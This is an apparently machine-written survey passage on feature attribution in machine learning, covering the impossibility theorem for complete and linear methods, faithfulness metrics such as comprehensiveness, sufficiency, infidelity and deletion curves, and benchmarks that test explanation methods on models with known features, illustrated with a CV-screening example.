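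Users don't choose a baseline for LRP, but Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as equivalent to DeepLIFT, a related method, with every neuron's reference activation set to zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. The OR rule provides an example. For A and B between 0 and 1, these two networks always have equal outputs:

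- ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1)
- 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

At the input (1,1), the basic rule gives each feature a score of 0.5 in the first network. In the second network, the only hidden neuron is inactive, so the ε-rule passes no relevance back to the features and both score 0. A tester who wants to know how the output depends on the input would not want the scores to change with the network's internal structure.

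### Equal scores for different behaviour

The table compares the scores at (1,1) with what happens when someone removes the keyword. A and B have equal scores in every row.

| Measure at (1,1) | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, each feature | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME with equal weights, each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
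| LIME favouring similar CVs, each feature | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Output after removing B alone | 0 | 1 |

An applicant who sees "keyword: 0.5" cannot tell whether deleting the keyword would lead to rejection. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the difference between the outputs at (1,1) and (0,0), which is 1 under both rules. The gradient matches the effect of removing B, but only because the smooth versions of the rules are linear in each feature separately. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure the output after removing the top-scoring features or keeping only those features, would also distinguish the two rules.

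A score of zero can also mislead. Suppose a rule accepts applicants with exactly one of the two features. For an applicant with both, (1,1), adding the keyword first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its Shapley value is 0. Integrated Gradients also gives 0 on the smooth version of the rule, A + B − 2AB. But deleting the keyword changes the decision from reject to accept.

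According to *Null importance* (2026), when v(S) describes interventions on the features, a feature with no causal effect on the output has a Shapley value of zero, but a zero can also come from positive and negative contributions that cancel. *MinShap* (2026) shows a different mismatch in scores that measure how well features predict an outcome. In its example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ affects the outcome directly. X₁ adds no information once X₃ is known, but its Shapley value is positive because it is informative before the other features are known.

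### The impossibility theorem

People often take a positive score to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* calls it essential that a score's sign carry this kind of information. If a larger hippocampus makes a model more likely to classify a brain as healthy, the hippocampus should get a positive score for "healthy". Others take a score near zero to mean that the feature has no effect. One analysis of cancer trials concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

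Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe in general for methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the model's output at x minus its average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

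Integrated Gradients has both properties under mild smoothness conditions, and so does marginal SHAP. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

One can treat the user of attribution scores as someone running a statistical test with only those scores as evidence, choosing between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near an input x. To identify a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, the user tests the null hypothesis that the output stays the same when the feature moves by up to δ against the alternative that the output changes by at least ε. For *recourse*, which means advising someone what to change to get a better result, the user tests whether raising or lowering the feature gives a higher output on average.

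*Specificity* is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any way of using its scores,

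specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no test based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing. The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around x, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour of interest near x combined with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks built from ReLUs can represent such functions.

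A numerical example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a CV has 500 words, the baseline is an empty CV, and length contributes to the match score separately from everything else. By linearity and completeness, the score for length must equal its contribution at 500 words minus its contribution at 0. Here are three possible models:

| Model | 0 words | 300 words | 500 words | Effect of more words near 500 | Attribution to length |
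|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0 | 10 | 10 | None | 10 |
| Rises steadily | 0 | 6 | 10 | Raises the score | 10 |
| Rises, then falls | 0 | 14 | 10 | Lowers the score | 10 |

The applicant can't tell from the attribution of 10 whether to write more, write less or leave the length alone. Conversely, models that behave identically near an input can have different attributions. A model whose length contribution stays at 8 up to 400 words and then rises by 2 per 100 words behaves exactly like the second model between 400 and 600 words, but its attribution for length is only 2. The general proof builds its counterexamples the same way, by fixing the behaviour near x and adjusting the slope further away until the score is the required number.

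The gradient avoids this problem because it does not depend on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient can determine whether the output responds to a feature, but complete and linear methods cannot.

They also give an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They claim that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time. The proof leaves out the baseline's mean, so it works when that mean is zero, but the claim can fail otherwise. For example, with n = 2 and a single baseline point at 0.8, which the stated conditions allow, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models.

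### Experiments on eight datasets

A worst case might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test examples.

To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of each example and moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, they checked whether the average output was higher when the feature increased or when it decreased. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of comparable changes to other examples. They then tried to predict these answers from the attribution scores, using 40 cut-offs.

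SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of all zeros generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing.

The results for tables are stronger evidence than those for images. On images, the researchers tested individual pixels, which may have little effect on their own, and the SHAP software blocked out groups of pixels instead of calculating exact values. The test also suits local methods because it is about small changes. Removing a keyword entirely is a larger change, and a local slope may be useless for predicting its effect.

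### Querying the model repeatedly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ, a tester can draw n random values in that range and report reliance if any of them changes the output. This never reports reliance where there is none. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, they give the sensitivity as

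1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give 92%. If the effect appears only at the very edge of the range, reaching 90% takes about eleven evaluations.

The number of model evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, with the same settings, sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for ten pixels that might contain a watermark. That may be practical for a small model but would be slow for a large one, especially across thousands of inputs. Two evaluations are enough to find out whether a single yes-or-no feature, such as the CV keyword, matters for one applicant.

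### Limits of the theorem and later results

Under the theorem, attribution scores guarantee nothing when the user knows only that the model belongs to a rich class, though some attributions may still be right. Lundberg and Lee show that a linear model's marginal SHAP score is wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), so anyone who knows the average can recover the coefficient wᵢ unless xᵢ equals its average. Someone who knows that a longer CV never lowers its score can also rule out the third model in the length example. The theorem does not cover the two-feature CV rules because their features take only two values, but those rules show a similar failure.

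The theorem limits how much a user can infer from attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated and equally accurate models rely on different ones, no ranking that orders every pair of features can be both faithful to each model and the same across models. For example, a faithful ranking puts experience first for "A only" and the keyword first for "B only".

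Some newer methods lack one or both of the theorem's properties. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores components inside language models, is neither complete nor linear. Only the differences between its scores matter, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The theorem doesn't apply to this method, but that is not evidence that its scores predict the effect of a change.

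*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes corrected SHAP scores that are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. That would fix the misleading zero in the "exactly one" rule. In this line of research, a feature usually counts as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the output. Under OR, experience and the keyword each guarantee acceptance on their own, so both are relevant at (1,1) even though removing either one changes nothing. The applicant therefore still couldn't tell from a non-zero score whether removing the keyword would change the outcome.

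Scoring groups of features can represent effects that one score per feature cannot. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measures how far the scores of a set of features are from the change in output when that set is inserted into an empty input. The paper proves that for some simple polynomials, one score per feature must leave a total error above a certain bound. In its calculations, the bound grows exponentially with the number of features. Scores for suitable groups can reduce the error to zero.

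For both CV rules, AND and OR, any pair of individual scores leaves a total error of at least 1 over the four possible sets. Group scores describe both rules exactly. For AND, the pair scores 1 and each feature alone scores 0. For OR, experience and the keyword each score 1 and the pair scores −1, because the second feature adds nothing once the first is present. Match scores raise a similar problem, since a word in a CV may count only in combination with a word in the job advert.

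The result guarantees that suitable groups exist, but someone still has to find them. You et al. train one component to choose the groups and another to weight them, then add up the original model's predictions on each group. The scores describe this combined system exactly, but the original model may behave differently on the full input, so an auditor would still need to test it directly.

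## How the faithfulness of an attribution is measured

Most tests of an explanation's faithfulness change the features it identifies and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. Comparing the explanation with people's expectations cannot replace these tests. In the "pointing game", a common test for image models, an explanation passes if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that someone drew around the object. It can pass even if the model relies on pixels outside the box. Sarpong and Commey object that such tests mix faithfulness with plausibility.

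Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, put eight tests into a common notation. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the class it predicted for x. That class stays fixed when the tester changes the input. In the CV example, x is an applicant with both features, (1,1), whom all four rules accept, so s(x) = 1. Deleting a feature means setting it to 0.

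### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A *rationale* is a subset of the input's features offered as the reason for an output, without scores. A tester can also make one from an attribution by taking the k features with the highest scores. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for rationales in 2020. If R is the rationale,

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with everything except R deleted)

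A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output depended on the features in R. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means those features support the output on their own.

Here are the results for the rationale {B}, the keyword.

| Model | Output without B | Output with B alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 (bad) | 1 (bad) |
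| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 (good) | 0 (good) |
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 1 (good) | 1 (bad) |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 (bad) | 0 (good) |

For the applicant, the keyword is necessary but not sufficient under AND, and sufficient but not necessary under OR. The same rationale therefore correctly passes one test and fails the other. Reporting the two scores separately distinguishes all four rules, while averaging them would make AND and OR look the same.

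The rationale {A, B} passes both tests on all four models, even though the models "A only" and "B only" each ignore one of its features. A rationale that contains the whole input always gets a perfect sufficiency score, so testers should compare rationales of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over rationales made from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words or word pieces in a text.

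### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ignore the size of the attribution scores. *Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how well the scores predict changes in the output. Let φ be the list of attribution scores and I a change subtracted from the input. Then

infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

The product φ·I is the sum of each feature's score times the change in that feature. This is the drop in output predicted from the attribution, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual drop. An infidelity of 0 means that the predicted and actual drops were equal in every case.

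The tester has to choose which changes to average over, and that choice can determine which attribution scores better. At (1,1), the gradient gives each feature 1 under AND and 0 under OR, while Shapley values give each feature 0.5 under both rules. The infidelities below are the same for AND and OR.

| Deletions, all equally likely | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, B alone | 0 | 0.25 |
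| A alone, B alone, both together | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Both together | 1 | 0 |

The gradient exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature but not the effect of deleting them together, while Shapley values exactly predict only the joint effect. Deleting one feature at a time therefore favors the gradient, but adding the joint deletion to the test reverses the ranking.

Some attribution methods are almost identical to the test. *Feature ablation* scores each feature by how much removing it changes the output. If the features are yes-or-no and the test deletes them one at a time using the same baseline, the method's infidelity is zero by construction, so this result only confirms that the test repeated the same calculation.

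### Deletion and insertion curves

A *deletion curve* tests a whole ranking of features:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Delete the top feature and record the model's score.
3. Delete the next feature as well, record the score again, and continue down the list.
4. Plot the score against the number of deleted features.

If the ranking is good, the curve falls steeply at first and then levels off. Deleting the lowest-ranked features first should give a flat curve that drops near the end. One summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop over the first L steps:

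AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σ [s(x) − s(x with the top k features deleted)], for k = 0 to L

Samek and colleagues proposed this test for images, ranking blocks of 9 × 9 pixels and replacing them with random values. Other researchers report the area under the curve, where lower is better. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets, replacing table columns with baseline values one by one. They conclude that the quality of explanations depends mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features, and does not always track the model's accuracy.

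AOPC values from different models are hard to compare. For "B only", ranking the keyword first gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0, for an AOPC of 0.67, while ranking experience first gives 1, 1 and 0, for an AOPC of 0.33. But under AND every ranking gets 0.67, and under OR every ranking gets 0.33. A low value can therefore mean that the ranking is wrong or that the features can replace each other. Comparing the ranking with random ones on the same model and input helps to tell which.

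Deletion curves also depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two attributions for three features, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). Both produce the same order of deletion and so the same curve, although only the second implies that the third feature matters far more than the others.

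Methods that highlight different features can get nearly equal results on a deletion test, so a good result doesn't show that one explanation is the correct one. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Changing the location with the highest gradient score altered the network's decision in about 47–52% of steps. Averaged over six versions of the network, the rates for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were within 2 percentage points of the gradient's, but the three methods did not all rank the same type of constraint highest.

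An *insertion curve* starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a fast rise in the model's score suggests a faithful ranking. The starting point matters. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from language, defines its deletion score as the fall in the predicted probability of dementia after masking selected words, and its insertion score as the rise after restoring them. If nothing else is masked at the start, restoring those words recovers the original text, so the two scores are equal and the insertion score adds no evidence.

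These tests can be used whether or not the model's answers are correct. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) ran insertion tests on a model that answers questions about images. The best of eight attribution methods scored 0.603 where the model's answers were correct and 0.591 where they were wrong.

### Three choices behind every criterion

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Deleting feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and deleting feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-scoring features of each as its rationale.

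| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | {1, 2} | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | {2, 3} | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one criterion. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but it does badly on sufficiency because features 1 and 2 alone score only 1 point. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score. Dividing every number by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing the rankings.

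The paper traces such reversals to three choices, which together make up a *faithfulness specification*:

- which changed inputs to compare with the original
- how to assess the model's response to each one
- how to aggregate the assessments into a single number.

Here are the choices behind the eight criteria in the paper.

| Criterion | Changed input | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
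| Infidelity | A random change to x | The attribution predicts the change in score | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | A random set of n features replaced | Larger drops go with larger total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale deleted | The score falls | One comparison |
| AOPC | The top k features replaced, for several k | The score falls | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to the top k features | The score moves in either direction | Mean |
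| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Only the top k features restored, for several k | The score is high | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to all other features | The score stays the same | Mean |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these differences are not errors in measuring one quantity. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but a rationale such as {B} could mean either that the output depends on the keyword or that the keyword is enough for acceptance. Similarly, a list of scores could be a set of predictions, a ranking or a way to pick out a few features. People therefore have to decide what an explanation is for before choosing a test.

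This is convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, where AND and OR show that both claims are meaningful and different. The paper also argues that the criteria share one idea of accuracy, but this is weaker evidence of agreement in the field, because its framework admits only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal calculations would reject all eight criteria.

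### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rule, these must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", so they have to be faithful to the lender's model. One purpose of the law is to discourage discrimination, which a lender could conceal if it were free to give a harmless reason instead of the real one. Another is to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications.

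Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons listed in the notice. Their method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It divides the difference between the two in the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default) among the factors. The notice then lists the k factors with the largest shares.

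Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranks notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation, which replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. A notice scores well if the log-odds tend to fall further when the replaced group includes more of the factors the notice names.

They find good reasons to use a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The notice must explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and an example in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Such a profile also shows applicants where they fell short. The bank's method allows this choice, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

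The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting any other factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

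Applying comprehensiveness and sufficiency to the log-odds in this example shows how much depends on the criterion.

| Reasons in the notice | Total Shapley share | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Credit use, late payments | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The notice with the largest Shapley share also has the best sufficiency score. But a notice naming credit use and late payments scores better on comprehensiveness and would help an applicant more. Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone doesn't work in every case, though. Under the OR rule, a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, so if both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, and the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking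 must still justify how it divides joint effects, and they leave the choices of assessment and aggregation to later work.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

All of these tests run the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Blocks of random pixels in a photograph could confuse a classifier no matter what they covered. The score would then fall because the picture is strange, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the covered pixels mattered. Hooker and Mentch made the same objection to shuffling. In both cases, the objection is weaker when the altered inputs could really occur, as in the CV example.

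ROAR (remove and retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to avoid the problem by making the altered inputs familiar:

1. Compute an attribution for every example in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring features in each example.
3. Train a new model on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.

A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution, since it suggests that the removed features carried more of the useful information.

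To show how this can go wrong, Li and colleagues removed 70% of the pixels in each image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in two ways. One removed a circle in the centre, where the object usually is. The other removed the centre and a small area at the edge whose position depended on the class. The original model did badly on both sets, with accuracies of 24% and 29%. After retraining, accuracy was 60% with the plain circle (the caption of the chart gives 66%) and 88% with the extra area, because the retrained model had learned to identify the class from the shape of the removed area. An attribution method that highlights differently shaped areas for different classes could reveal the class in the same way, and ROAR would then underrate the method.

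ROAR also shares the weakness of retraining without a feature, because the new model can use a redundant feature instead. If an attribution for "B only" correctly named the keyword, ROAR would therefore count it as a failure on the company's data.

### Training a model on the inputs used in the test

Another response is to include masked inputs in the model's training from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Their definition of faithfulness names a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, and it has two conditions:

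- *Agreement*: for each intervention, the change in output that the attribution predicts differs from the actual change by at most ξ.
- *Validity*: the model's training covered the altered inputs or internal states that the interventions produce.

Agreement resembles infidelity, but it checks every intervention separately instead of averaging the errors, so one bad prediction is enough to fail. This condition is hard to meet even for small models. For AND or OR at the input (1,1), where either feature or both can be deleted, every pair of scores mispredicts the change from at least one deletion by 1/3 or more.

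Deletion tests are not valid on most language models, because these models learn by predicting the next word from intact text. Steerling-8B instead learns by filling in gaps. During training, a random share of the tokens (words or word pieces) is replaced with a mask symbol, and the model predicts what was there. The mask therefore comes to represent "no information at this position", and Madsen and colleagues use it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

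This only partly meets the paper's own validity condition. Integrated Gradients evaluates the model at points between the mask embedding and the real token's embedding. In training, each token is either masked or intact, so the model never saw the points in between, although the paper describes the path as made up of states from training. Masking a token outright and measuring the change would fit the condition better.

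The model also has a layer that writes each output score as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Because this sum is exact, removing a concept's term from it changes the score by that concept's contribution. In Steerling-8B, labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. The paper's four interpretability measures all test this layer, and none tests whether the input attributions predict the effect of masking a token.

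Adding the concept layer seems to reduce capability moderately. In models across three orders of magnitude of computing power, it slightly changed how performance improved with scale. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Too much masking, however, lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak as the typical share of masked tokens rose towards 80%. In short follow-up runs, spreading the masking more evenly raised MMLU accuracy from 29.8% to 41.6%, while continued heavy masking lowered it to 28%.

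An experiment on the concepts gives the best evidence that validity matters. The researchers added a concept's direction to the model's internal state and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. Before the model had any training on such changes, adding the direction brought out the concept slightly better than a written instruction did (1.07 against 0.91), but the text quality was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. In a later comparison of two otherwise identical runs, adding training on these changes raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 and the concept score from 1.21 to 1.24. The model responded better to a familiar intervention, but the extra training taught it the desired response, so the improvement is little evidence of how the earlier model used its concepts.

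Training a model on masked inputs can also change what a deletion test measures, because the model learns to fill gaps from context. Suppose the company trains a new matcher on its past CVs and masks some entries at random. Experience and the keyword always coincide in those data, so the matcher can use experience whenever the keyword is masked. It might then accept an applicant when the keyword is masked but reject the same applicant when the keyword is set to 0. The masking test would not detect that the decision depends on the keyword.

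## Testing explanation methods on models whose features are known

A heat map that highlights what people expect to see is plausible, but it may not be faithful. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that SmoothGrad's developers proposed it as an improvement on plain gradients because its maps are less noisy and easier to read, although an accurate map might not be smooth. Deletion tests don't depend on people's expectations, but they can fail when the altered inputs are unlike the model's training data.

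Testers can also build a model whose relevant features they already know and check whether the explanation finds them. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) notes that "ground truth" can mean either the features that determine the right answer or the features that influence the model's output. A test of faithfulness needs the features that influence the output, even if they are spurious.

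### Planting a feature in the data

If a watermark is added to every X-ray that shows cancer, a model could still learn the medical signs instead of the watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore make the original features less useful before adding the planted feature. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so a model that ignores the planted feature can expect an accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.5 the labels are random, and any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the planted feature.

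Suppose the company removes the job title from every CV, sets the correct answer for each CV to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and then adds the title to the CVs whose answer is 1. Let A stand for experience and B for the job title. If half the applicants have experience, the rule "A only" is right 50% of the time, "A AND B" and "A OR B" are each right 75% of the time, and "B only" is always right. A model that scores close to 100% must therefore base its decisions almost entirely on the job title.

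In their main image experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers to distinguish similar bird species, using random labels and one of five artefacts: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. They examined the 70% of classifiers that were more than 95% accurate and measured what percentage of the attribution, ignoring signs, fell in the region that the artefact could change. A correct attribution map would have close to 100% there, while a random map would have a percentage equal to the region's share of the image.

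SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions covering 40% of the image. Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and Grad-CAM, which builds a map from the activations of a late layer, did worse. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead people about the reason for a negative answer.

The researchers also changed every article in a set of randomly labelled beer reviews to "the" if the label was positive and "a" if it was negative. A model learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Some people explain a model's output by its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the model's summary of a text. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

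A low score in these tests shows that a method credits features that had little effect on the model's decisions. Some of the shortfall may not be error, because high accuracy only guarantees which class the model chooses, and its confidence may still vary with the rest of the picture. A high score supports trusting the method only on similar artefacts. For example, SHAP's score rose as watermarks became more visible but showed no consistent trend for the other artefacts.

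According to Sarpong and Commey, Bastings and colleagues use a similar protocol for text. They plant words in the data, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether attributions rank those words near the top.

### Setting the weights by hand

A model that must use a planted region may still use only part of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that correctly ignored the centre would therefore have failed a test that required it to highlight both sets of objects, so the researchers set the weights of their test networks themselves.

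The researchers' main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. It detects each colour and counts its pixels, so all the coloured pixels matter equally. Pixels of the target colour raise that colour's probability, and pixels of the other colours lower it. The researchers scored each method with F1, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the attribution covers. They chose 0.5 as the pass mark, which is not the score of a random map.

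- Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of the image, failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey.
- LIME passed or failed depending on which algorithm divided the image into patches.
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when the test ignored signs. It failed when the test considered only positive or only negative contributions.
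- Grad-CAM passed on positive contributions, after the researchers blurred the correct map to match its low resolution.

The baseline result is worrying because black and very dark grey are almost the same colour, and nobody knows the true baseline for an ordinary trained network.

An explanation method that fails on a network whose features are known is unreliable for at least one network of a conventional design, but a method that passes may still fail on other networks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

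They also used the known answers to check insertion and deletion tests. When they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, the ranking of methods by insertion had a correlation of 0.02 with the correct ranking, compared with 0.42 otherwise. For deletion, the correlation was 0.47 instead of 0.61.

### Cutting off part of the input

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, keep a network's trained weights but remove some of its connections. They arrange four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and give each one a separate output that receives nothing from the other three. Any attribution to a disconnected photograph is therefore wrong. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the connected photograph, so attribution spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

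Gradients, Integrated Gradients and related methods scored almost perfectly, but this result follows from the test's design, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero. Grad-CAM assigned importance to two photographs of the same class when only one was connected to the output. RISE, which averages the output over many random masks, produced noisy maps for about half the images.

An explanation method that fails this test is definitely wrong about what can influence the output. Conditional SHAP would fail the same test on "B only", since it gives some credit to experience. Passing is only weak evidence that a method is accurate because the test cannot show whether the scores within the connected photograph are right, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

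### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test that needs no planted feature. Replacing a network's weights with random values destroys what it has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change. They randomized the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the new heat maps with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the heat maps with those of normally trained networks.

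Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, although it did almost perfectly on the photograph grids. This method is a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

After the top layers were randomized, the rank correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients scores fell to about zero when signs were counted. But the maps still showed the outline of the original object, because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. Someone looking only at the maps could easily mistake them for explanations of a trained network.

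A method that fails this test cannot explain what a network has learned. Passing shows only that the method's scores depend on the weights. A program that used the weights to generate random numbers would also pass. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that methods that score features by removing them pass the test reliably.

Researchers still use the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a later version that makes the results more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of each input. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the test to Aurora, a weather model. Integrated Gradients and RISE both passed because their maps became almost uniform once all the weights were random. The paper treats passing as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an attribution.

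### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks still find large errors in explanation methods, and the best method depends on the model. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, such as AND, OR, or features that cancel each other. They also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The table shows the mean squared error on the hand-built networks, where 0 is perfect, and the share of attribution given to the trigger word, where 1 is perfect.

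| Method | AND | OR | Cancelling features | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.040 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.669 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.355 | 0.352 | 0.470 | 0.135 |
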